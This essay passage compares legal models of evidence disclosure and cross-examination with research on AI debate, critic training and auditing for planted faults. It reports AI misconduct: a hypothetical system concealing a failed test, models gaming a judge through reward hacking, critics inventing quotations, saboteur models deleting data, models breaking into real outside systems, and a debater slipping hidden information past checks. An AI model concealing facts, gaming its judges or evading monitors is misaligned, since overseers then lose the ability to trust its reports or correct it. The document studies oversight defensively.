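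Nobody is deceived by the lie, but the plaintiff still has to tell it, because the judge will subtract the expected exaggeration whether or not the plaintiff exaggerates. An honest plaintiff would therefore receive too little. The size of the exaggeration has no significance in itself, because it follows from the cost formula.

An adverse fact can stay hidden in this model because revealing it would cost the other party more than that party would gain. If the true damages are 105, the defendant knows that it owes more than the judge expects and says nothing. The plaintiff also knows, but would have to spend 10 to gain 5.

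In the judge-led version, the judge decides beforehand whether to hear nobody, one party or both. In *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, Emons and Fluet show that a party heard alone exaggerates by a full unit. When both testify, the judge averages their claims, so each claim has half the weight and each party exaggerates by only half a unit. If γ is the cost of hearing each party, hearing both costs 2γ + 0.25 in total and hearing one costs γ + 0.5, so hearing both costs less when γ is below 0.25. If the parties testify in turn, both can be truthful, because the second would respond to an exaggeration by the first with one of its own.

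Which procedure is better overall depends on how much society cares about errors compared with costs. In their 2011 version, Emons and Fluet compare the two, starting with the simpler case in which parties can stay silent but not lie. Suppose that testifying costs 1, that the true amount follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that an error of one unit counts as a loss of 1. The judge-led procedure then costs 1 per case, either in testimony if the judge hears a party or in errors if the judge hears nobody. Under the party-led procedure, somebody testifies in about 32% of cases, which costs 0.32, and errors in the remaining cases add 0.20, for a total of 0.52.

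Party-led procedure does better here because the parties know when testimony is worth having and the judge does not. The ranking changes if the weight on errors is below about 0.4 or above about 3.4, because a judge who hardly cares about errors can refuse all testimony and one who cares a great deal can always require it. Judge-led procedure does better in this model for a court that wants every significant adverse fact and will pay for it.

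All of this assumes that both parties know the true amount, as they might in a dispute over the cost of a repair they have both inspected. In version B of the pump case, the factory would benefit from speaking but doesn't know there is anything to say. Compulsory production could give it that knowledge, and would also leave less room for exaggeration if the document itself proved the amount. But the parties would still stay silent between 90 and 110, because they are silent over the same range in the version of the model without lying. Production would shrink that range only if it made the facts cheaper to prove.

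### What cross-examination does to the search

Wigmore praised cross-examination as an engine for discovering the truth, but he also warned that a lawyer can use it to make the truth look like falsehood. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) built a model in which cross-examination does both.

In this model, the plaintiff has the burden of proof, and each side decides how hard to look for evidence. One item of evidence always exists, and in the main example it points to the correct outcome 70% of the time. In half of all cases there is also a second, conclusive item. A party whose search succeeds finds all the evidence that exists.

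In the pump case, the first item might be a maintenance log that suggests the bearing was weak, and the second a control-room recording that shows the factory's staff letting the pump run dry. This time the factory hides the adverse fact by showing the log and not mentioning the recording. If the maker hasn't found the recording, the judge can't tell whether it exists.

Cross-examination tests whether the factory has left something out. Harsher questioning exposes more witnesses who are concealing evidence, but it also makes more honest witnesses fail. The maker's lawyer wants the factory to fail as often as possible. The judge knows this, and would ignore a failed cross-examination if honest witnesses failed too easily. So the lawyer makes the questions as harsh as possible without leading the judge to ignore a failure. At that level of harshness, a failure leaves the judge exactly undecided,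 and the factory loses because it has the burden of proof.

A judge who is exactly undecided is equally likely to be wrong whichever side wins. The questioning has therefore replaced some wrong decisions for the factory with wrong decisions for the maker, without reducing the total number of errors.

Both sides then search less. The maker can attack the factory's evidence instead of finding its own, and the factory is less likely to win with what it finds. The table gives the results of the main example.

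| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiff fails questioning | Concealing plaintiff fails questioning | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 86% | 50% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 84% | 41% | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |

A judge with direct access to all the evidence would be right 85% of the time.

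The last row adds redirect examination, in which the witness's own side asks further questions to repair the damage. A skilled cross-examiner stops before the question that would let the witness explain, but the other lawyer can then ask it. This helps far more honest witnesses than dishonest ones. The cross-examiner also has to choose fairer questions, since the other lawyer could expose a trick on redirect.

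The improvement over no questioning is small and isn't guaranteed. Fluet and Lanzi also tried a second set of possible questions, which made it easier to raise suspicion than to remove it. With these questions, 71.7% of decisions were correct with cross-examination alone and 76.0% with redirect added, both below the 76.8% without any questioning. The judge learned more from each witness, but the parties had found less evidence.

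In Fluet and Lanzi's model, cross-examination and redirect together have the same effect as questioning by a neutral person, such as the judge. This supports the German practice of letting the judge question witnesses first. Fluet and Lanzi also mention a proposal for American college hearings on sexual assault, in which the accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose those most likely to clarify the case.

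The equivalence holds only if the judge can ask the same questions as the lawyers. A German judge may come close to this. An American judge usually doesn't know the file well enough, and would do better to leave the questioning to two lawyers and make sure that both get to ask questions.

Cross-examination in this model also applies only to a party that presents something. A defendant who might fail the test and doesn't have the burden of proof will present only decisive evidence and otherwise say nothing. In version B, the pump maker can do the same by never mentioning its tests. In an American case, the factory could still depose the maker's engineers.

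Fluet and Lanzi note that forcing people to disclose information can backfire in a similar way, because the right to hide bad results is often part of the reason for looking. Their model doesn't include compulsory production, but its effect can be calculated from the numbers in their main example. If each side must hand over everything it finds and always obeys, the defendant stops searching, since it wins if nobody finds anything. The plaintiff searches almost as hard as before and succeeds 84% of the time instead of 86%, because only about 7% of its expected wins had depended on hiding something. The court reaches the right decision in 79.4% of cases, more than under any of the procedures in the table.

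That advantage would shrink or disappear if being able to hide bad results were a larger part of the reason to search. It also depends on parties complying. If the factory can delete the recording unnoticed, the judge again has only the maintenance log and must rely on questioning to find out whether anything is missing.

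## Does debate between AI systems bring out facts that one system would leave out?

Suppose the pump maker asks an AI system to write and test the software that controls its pumps. The system runs five tests, one of which fails, and reports only that four tests passed. The engineer who must approve the software is the overseer, the person who judges whether the system's work is acceptable. The failed test is an adverse fact, and the engineer faces the same problem as a judge who depends on what a better-informed party chooses to mention.

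An AI system may leave facts out because of how its developer trained it. In one common method, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards answers that earn high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, this method trains the model to sound truthful rather than to tell the truth.

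Debate is a proposed remedy that resembles party-led procedure. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single system argue for one answer.

### Debaters as parties, records as documents

In a debate, the two systems act as the parties and their lawyers, and the overseer acts as the judge. The documents are whatever the debaters can read and quote, such as a source text, a test log or a record of the steps a system took. In the software example, a second system would argue that the software is not ready. If it can read the test log, it has a strong incentive to quote the failed test.

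Critics of party-led courts complain that the side with the better lawyer has an advantage. Michael and colleagues point out that a debate can avoid this by using the same model on both sides. They also explain that an overseer can't simply appoint a neutral AI investigator instead, because someone would first have to train it to seek the truth. Nobody knows how to do this reliably for a system that knows more than its trainers.

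However, two copies of the same model may share blind spots. If the model does not recognise a sensor reading as a sign of a fault, it will probably miss the reading whichever side it argues for. Opposing lawyers can share a blind spot too, but they at least come from different firms and talk to different witnesses.

The debaters also have no client, only the reward that their developer attaches to winning. A lawyer's client was often present at the events, can contradict a false account of them, and has to live with the result.

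The most important difference for adverse facts is that most debates give a debater no right to demand its opponent's records. This is easy to overlook because in many experiments both debaters read the same text from the start, as if each had already handed over all its documents to the other. If the second system in the software example cannot see the test log, it is in the same position as the factory in version B and can do little more than ask whether there were other tests.

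### Stories the judge could not read

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). They argued that lying should be harder than refuting a lie, so a debater does better to avoid false claims that its opponent is likely to expose. The judge does not have to understand the entire subject. As Holland, Zhu and Xue describe the idea in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the debaters break a hard question into smaller disagreements until they reach one that the judge can resolve.

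Michael and colleagues tested this with human debaters, who stood in for more capable future AI systems. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science fiction story of about 27,700 characters, and each had to defend one of two possible answers to a question about it. Only one answer was correct. The judge saw only the question and the two answers.

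In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software certified as genuine. The judge could ask questions and stated how likely each answer was to be correct. After each round, the judge either stopped or accepted a small penalty to hear more. In consultancy, a single debater had twice as much space and defended the wrong answer half of the time.

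Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

Judges did better with debaters than with consultants, although debaters showed them less of the story, quoting 3.5% of it on average compared with 5.8% for consultants. A consultant defending the wrong answer could quote at length and still leave out the passage that mattered. If a debater did this, the opponent had read the same story and could quote the missing passage.

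The researchers also found that in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong (roughly 13 of about 25), the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument that the honest debater did make. Debate therefore did not guarantee that the decisive passage came out, but it included an honest debater who knew the story and had a motive to bring the passage out.

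The ten-point gap should be read with some caution, because the researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they started collecting debates, and the group of participants changed over time. Consultancy is also a harsh comparison because, unlike an ordinary AI assistant, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4, then a leading language model, did the arguing instead of humans. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 had access to the story but seems to have had trouble choosing which passages to quote. It quoted less than half as much of the story as the human debaters did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when the AI consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than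 when it defended the right one (74%).

### Answers the judge can see

With the hidden stories, debate helped by revealing evidence that the judge could not see. It might also help a judge check an answer that is in full view, such as a computer program with a subtle error. In that case, the adverse fact is a flaw that the judge has in front of it but fails to notice.

Results from 2024 suggested that debate is better at giving a judge missing information than at helping it assess material it already has. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when a text was hidden from the judge, while Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weak or no effects when the judge could see the same material as the debaters.

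*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) examined when the second benefit appears. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, read the solution and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. The proposer defended its own solution, so no model had to argue for an answer it would not have given.

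The researchers scored the judge using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is only about 41% because it caught none of the incorrect solutions.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1, debate compared with consultancy | How often the judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
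|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points (+7.3 with simpler instructions) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings. The changes in the other two pairings could easily be due to chance. The last column covers cases where the judge reached the right verdict.

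Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings. Neither held in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of working through the problem itself as it had previously. Allen and his co-authors had a similar fear about German judges who adopt a court expert's opinion in stock phrases.

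The five pairings cannot show which condition matters more, because the two always appeared together. Both plausibly matter, since a critic must see something the judge doesn't in order to add anything, and the judge must check objections to tell good ones from bad.

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving incorrect solutions. For example, the critic might supply an input that made the program fail, which the judge could then work through. Judges who saw only the opening statements did as well as judges who also saw the rebuttals, so an overseer who wants a single verdict could ask for only one independent critique.

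### Training a model with a critic

The models in these experiments did not learn from the verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied models that do. Their model solved mathematics problems, a weaker model judged the solutions, and training rewarded solutions that persuaded the judge. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

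Without a critic, the model quickly began to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and it did so in nearly every solution by 60% of the way through training. The judge's own reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse.

The researchers then trained the same model to play both solver and critic, and rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model that learned from the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but the fact that accuracy did not collapse afterwards probably matters more, because a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

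The critics were far from candid. The researchers told some of them to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, but the reward for winning overrode this instruction, and they ended up as combative as the critics who never received it. Lind and colleagues' law students followed their incentives in much the same way. A debater has no client, but a reward for winning seems to have the same effect as having one.

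Critics also learned to win by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit them to 150 words. The researchers think debaters will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The drawback of the limit is that a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critics invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed them. Adding a round in which the solver could reply made the judge more reliable. Redirect examination had a similar effect in Fluet and Lanzi's model.

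This result appears to conflict with the earlier finding that rebuttals add nothing, but the critics in that study had not been trained to win and seldom made up objections, so there was less for a rebuttal to correct. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from the extra round with their standard judge.

Neither the judge nor the opponent could see a player's working notes. A mathematical solution contains most of what a critic needs, so this may not have mattered much. It would matter in the software example, where the failed test might appear only in the notes.

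### Letting the models settle it between themselves

Debaters who want to win may leave out whatever helps the other side, so an alternative is to ask them to cooperate. Jiang, Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026). They took difficult multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level, and kept 620 on which two strong models disagreed and one was right.

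In the debate version, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and each could adopt the other's answer. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns. A much weaker model then chose the final answer.

| Method | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
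| Two models advising independently | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 62.1% |

The result for debate is worse than it looks, because one of the two models was always right and a judge who chose between their answers by tossing a coin would have scored 50%. On average, the debates did not help these judges tell which model was right.

The case for cooperation is also weaker than the averages suggest. Cooperation did much better than independent advice with one pair of models (67.6% against 54.6%) but slightly worse with the other (56.5% against 59.3%). An overseer who knew which model in each pair was better, and always followed it, would have scored 64.6%.

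Cooperation also leaves the judge little to do. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607, so most of the errors must have come from cases where the model with the right answer gave it up. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. German civil procedure has the same weakness in a stricter form, because the court must accept any fact the parties agree on.

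The researchers assume that both models reason honestly, and say that debate and cooperation are about equally vulnerable if one does not. This assumption excludes the situation in which adverse facts cause the most trouble. A system concealing a failed test would readily cooperate if its partner had not seen the log. Cooperation also lost its advantage with stronger judges, who did slightly better with debates.

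### Human judges and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 human participants and several AI judges. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft policy. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterward.

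The accuracy of people who read a debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance. The debate group started below 50%, so random guessing would have produced about half of its gain. The improvement was probably real, but 57.6% is modest for a question with two options. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

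The results for AI judges were more mixed than the title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also told some AI judges to start with a particular belief, which was true for half of them and false for the other half. Among these judges, debate helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro and made little difference to the other large commercial models. Three small open-source models, given beliefs in several ways, lost about 8 to 11 points on average.

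Carro and colleagues suggest debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges had probably seen many of the facts in training, which left the debaters little to reveal, while the human participants mostly had not seen them. This fits the earlier contrast between hidden and visible material, but it does not explain why Gemma got so much worse. It seems more likely that Gemma was a weak reader and the debaters talked it out of correct answers.

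The experiments also provide some indirect evidence on shared blind spots, though among judges rather than debaters. When three copies of one model discussed their verdicts, a judge who alone held the correct belief gave in to the majority more often (25.8%) than one who alone held the false belief (17.7%). In panels that mixed models, the pattern reversed, with the correct judge giving in 18.7% of the time and the mistaken judge 25.8%. The mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the mix of models may not be the only cause of the improvement. Even so, an overseer who has the choice would be wise to use debaters from different developers.

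What the judge pays attention to may also matter. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that participants who cited physical evidence for their decisions were right more often than the others. This is only an association, and careful people may be more likely to look at evidence. But it is consistent with what happened to the AI judges that stopped checking the critic's claims.

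### A correct verdict with facts missing

All of these experiments measure how often the judge picks the right answer, not how many adverse facts come out. Holland and colleagues analyse this gap mathematically. They study a version of debate in which one debater makes a series of estimates, the other may challenge any of them, and the judge checks the challenged ones. An estimate passes if it is close enough to the truth.

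That tolerance lets the debater shift its estimates slightly in a chosen direction, still win with the correct answer, and use the shifts to convey something else to the judge. Each shift is tiny, but the information adds up over many rounds. Checking for the same discrepancy over several rounds leaves the debater less room to do this, but it makes more work for the judge.

A debater has far more freedom in ordinary language, because it can choose which true statements to make and in what order. In the software example, both debaters might agree that the software is ready for a minor update without mentioning that the failed test concerned an emergency shutdown. The verdict on the update would be right, but an engineer who later relied on the debate to approve the software for a new pump could be badly misled.

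The Volkswagen judgment had the same limitation, since it did not decide which board members knew. An overseer usually has a wider interest than a court hearing one lawsuit, because the AI system will go on to do other work.

### Do the court experiments predict where debate helps?

In Block and Parker's court experiments, party-led procedure revealed a hidden fact more often than judge-led procedure when the opponent had a clue about it, and less often when the opponent had none. If this carries over to AI systems, debate should help bring out a damaging fact when the opposing debater knows something about it that the judge does not. The comparison below is an inference, because the debate studies were not designed to test it.

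| Situation | What the opposing debater knows | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden story, human debaters | The whole story | Debate helps | 84% against 74% |
| Hidden story, GPT-4 as debater | The whole story | Debate helps | No gain |
| Visible answer, critic better than the judge | Flaws that the judge tends to miss | Debate helps | Gains in three pairings |
| Visible answer, critic no better than the judge | Nothing extra | No gain | No gain in two pairings |
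| Hard questions, very weak judge | Often the right answer | Debate helps | About as good as a coin toss |
| A record that only one debater can see | Nothing, or a hint | Depends on the hint | No result |

The prediction is right in three of the five situations with a result. It fails for GPT-4, which had the whole story but rarely quoted the useful parts, and for the hard questions, where somebody had the relevant knowledge but the judge could not follow the argument. The opponent's knowledge therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for debate to help.

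Even the studies in which debate succeeded only weakly support the court result, because almost any theory would predict that a well-informed critic is more useful than an ignorant one. The debate studies do not address the more surprising half of that result, that the judge should take over the questioning when the opponent has no clue to follow, because none of them varied whether one debater held a record that the other had not seen.

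The missing experiment would not be hard to set up. Researchers could give one debater a test log with a failure in it. The opponent would get nothing in one version, a hint that a fifth test took place in another, and the right to demand the log in a third. In a fourth version, the judge would ask the questions or choose which claims to check, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) propose in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* for a person reviewing a single model's answer. Researchers could then count how often the failure came out and how often the judge was right.

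The economic models suggest that the version with the right to the log would do best, provided that the log is complete, but I would only be guessing until that experiment is run. An overseer is in a better position to grant that right than a court is. A court usually has to rely on the party that holds the evidence to search its own files, but a company that runs an AI system on its own computers can record every test automatically and give the log to the opposing debater before the debate begins.

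## How much can an overseer find by directing its own investigation of an AI system?

The engineer who must approve the pump software can read the test log, order more tests and have somebody look into anything odd, without waiting for a second AI system to object to the software. In this kind of evaluation, the overseer chooses the questions, appoints the investigator, and decides which records or internal measurements to inspect.

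A German judge also chooses the questions and the expert, but has to work from what the parties allege and cannot have the expert search the maker's files. The engineer is not limited to allegations, and can open the log and see that the system ran five tests when it reported four. Nobody has to suspect a fifth test first, so versions A and B no longer differ, at least for facts in the log.

An overseer outside the company that built the system can usually examine less than the company can. A customer who rents the system over the internet may see only its answers. The company also has the training data and the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the system behaves.

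The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator access close to the developer's own. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, and a developer that refuses faces a fine. Another online copy of *Article 92* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the power took effect.

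The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission can ask for, including source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and any access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the investigators looked at. A developer may object that an expert isn't independent, much as a party can in a German court, but the Commission decides what access the developer must give.

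### Fifty-six models with a planted fault

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an AI investigator finds a fault that researchers have put in a model. The team trained copies of an open language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each show one of 14 behaviours that a user might not notice. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, while treating everyone else normally. The team built four versions for each behaviour, 56 models in all, and the models rarely admitted the behaviour when asked.

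The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The researchers told it that the target model had a planted behaviour. It questioned the target for a fixed amount of work and then made ten guesses at the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target model with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
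|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The best added tool, a helper model that wrote varied inputs and returned all the results | 58.0% |
| Reports on 50 conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| An intervention meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

Conversation alone was enough to find behaviours such as flattery, which shows up in almost any exchange, but it worked badly for behaviours that need a particular trigger. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when specific laws came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs because, like the factory in version B, it had no reason to ask about the right subject.

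Giving the agent a measurement of the model's internal activity raised that figure to 8 of 16. The measurement picked up activity connected with AI governance, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias showed. Some other tools found this model's bias in 14 or 15 runs. Across all the models, however, tools that read or changed internal activity did worse than the best tools that only supplied inputs and collected answers.

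### Evidence the investigator could not use

The Petri reports helped agents catch some behaviours but made them worse at catching others, even though the agents could still hold their own conversations. With the reports, the number of runs out of 64 in which agents caught models that give in to users who are wrong rose from 17 to 41. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it fell from 60 to 37.

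Agents that read the reports questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with reports used their questions to follow up Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation, which the agents without reports rarely thought of. This result fits fairly well with Lon Fuller's warning that investigators settle on a theory too early.

Sometimes the agent had the relevant evidence but misread it. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The reports described this explicitly, but agents attributed it to a wish to please the user. Another model faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. An internal measurement pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

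Agents also failed to use helpful tools. In two thirds of the runs where they had to operate one of the text tools themselves, they never used it. German courts similarly seldom use their power under section 142 to order the production of documents. The honesty intervention, by contrast, did harm because models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated those.

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easy, while coming up with the right hypothesis is hard. An overseer who can easily test each of the ten guesses loses only a little time on the wrong ones, but an overseer who can't has no way to choose among them. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might need fewer guesses and less help with its tools.

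### What access to the training data adds

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) set a similar task for teams of people, who had different access to the model and its training data. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams detected the hidden objective, a form of reward hacking. They also cite a later exercise, *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), in which investigators who saw only the models' inputs and outputs could not identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

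Training data is probably the closest thing an AI developer has to the pump maker's files. An investigator can search it for odd patterns without knowing what to ask the model. But with only one failure among four teams, we can't tell whether access or the teams' skill made the difference, and some agents in AuditBench did worse with more material. The comparison supports giving investigators the records, but they may still miss the important evidence.

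### Audits of working models

Anyone can audit a released model to some extent by talking to it. Anthropic did this when it published Petri, running 111 scenarios on its own and other companies' models through their public interfaces. It rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest risk, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the result very provisional, partly because Sonnet 4.5 tended to speculate about whether it was being tested. The scenarios also limit what such an audit can find. When Anthropic later added 70 more, it said new scenarios increase the chance of finding unexpected behaviour.

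An overseer inside the company can do more. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They prepared five versions of Claude and trained three of them to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. An automated agent ran the test conversations. A researcher who did not know which versions were saboteurs then had two hours to review the results, and classified all five correctly.

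The agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into a single report. A German judge who dictates a summary of the testimony can lose a remark the same way. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the most suspicious conversations in full.

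Later in 2026, Anthropic had to look for faults that nobody had planted. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises that should have run without internet access. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that this search missed a batch of transcripts. Staff noticed the batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident in it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, and found nothing else as serious.

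Anthropic was searching its own files, as the pump maker does, and apparently in good faith. It noticed the gap only when it had to prepare the files for someone else.

Something similar happened at OpenAI after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026) noted in its second report on the incident that the transcripts it had received were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set during a further visit in August. An investigator with a right to return can ask for missing records if it can tell that they are missing.

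### Rerunning the witness

METR wants independent investigators to be able to read full transcripts, interview staff, search the training data, and run the models themselves, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A court can order something like the first three, but it has no equivalent of rerunning a model, because it cannot put a witness back into past events with one detail changed.

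Anthropic carried out roughly this kind of investigation with Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in its most serious incident. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and in July the company largely accepted that claim. Staff then restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript and varied the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

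The same statements misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the instructions, the actions and their results. With a second model, the reasoning helped the monitor, which would have caught the incident only because the model itself noticed and described the harm. An overseer with enough computing power could have one investigator read the record with the system's explanation and another read it without it.

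### Can anyone train a neutral investigator?

These investigations all relied partly on AI agents, so the objection from Michael and colleagues applies to them: a neutral AI investigator would first have to be trained to seek the truth. Debate is meant to create an incentive to do so, and an overseer who simply appoints such an investigator assumes that this training problem is already solved.

A partial answer is for the overseer to plant a fault in a model and score investigators on whether they find it. The overseer then needs to know only about that fault, not everything about the model. It can reward an investigator for being right, whereas a debate judge who doesn't know the answer can reward a debater only for being convincing. The overseer can also reward investigators for each finding, which removed the advantage of partisan advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's example.

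The test set also has to include models without faults. Every model in AuditBench has a fault, so an investigator trained only on such models could learn to accuse every model it examines. Treutlein and colleagues included two benign models, which their researcher also had to avoid accusing.

A good score on planted faults still may not carry over to unknown ones. Even within AuditBench, results on some models did not carry over well to others. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models to investigate and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation, although the best tool more than doubled it on easier models. Sheshadri and colleagues add that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than faults that develop more diffusely.

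The security incidents are a harsher test. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its staff had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. When they built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. That figure is probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, the fault seems to have been easy to trigger once somebody thought of the scenario.

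An overseer can use planted faults to estimate how many natural faults an investigator missed, but the estimate depends heavily on whether the two kinds are equally easy to find. Suppose an overseer plants 20 faults in a set of models, and the investigator finds 12 of them along with 6 natural faults. If the investigator finds natural faults at the same 60% rate, there were about 10 of them and it missed 4. If it finds only 30% of natural faults, there were about 20 and it missed 14. The investigator finds 60% of the planted faults in both cases, so the overseer can't tell from that rate alone whether it missed 4 natural faults or 14.

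Planted faults therefore only partly answer the objection. The overseer can use them to show that an investigator is useless, and to reward a good one for finding familiar kinds of fault. But the overseer still has to trust that an investigator who gets into the habit of looking for those will also look for unfamiliar kinds.

### Letting an opponent say where to look

If finding the right hypothesis is the hard part, an overseer could get hypotheses from an opposing model that has a reason to find fault. The overseer would still control the records and the questions, and the model would only propose what to look for.

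For the pump software, the engineer would give the opposing model the complete log. The model would return a list of suspected faults, each with the record or test that could confirm it. The engineer, or an investigator agent working for the engineer, would check these leads and also ask questions that the opposing model had not suggested. The opposing model would earn a reward only for leads that the checks confirmed, so it would gain nothing from a persuasive but false accusation as long as the checks were sound. German patent inspections already divide the work similarly, with the patent owner explaining what it suspects and a court-appointed expert inspecting for it.

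There is some evidence for each part. AuditBench supports bringing in a second source of hypotheses, and the law students in Lind and colleagues' study searched hardest when they represented a client with a weak case. The incomplete transcripts at Anthropic and OpenAI are a reason for the overseer to control the records instead of accepting a selection of them.

The debate experiments support checking every lead. Critics trained to win sometimes invented quotations, and criticism helped in the pairings where the judge worked through the problem itself. The overseer's own broad questions matter most when the log doesn't record a fact and the opponent has no clue to it. Block and Parker found that judge-led procedure was better at revealing a hidden fact in that situation.

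That last part has the weakest support, because the evidence comes from a laboratory experiment with people in a mock lawsuit, and no AI experiment has reproduced it. No study appears to have compared the whole arrangement with debate alone or with an investigator working alone.

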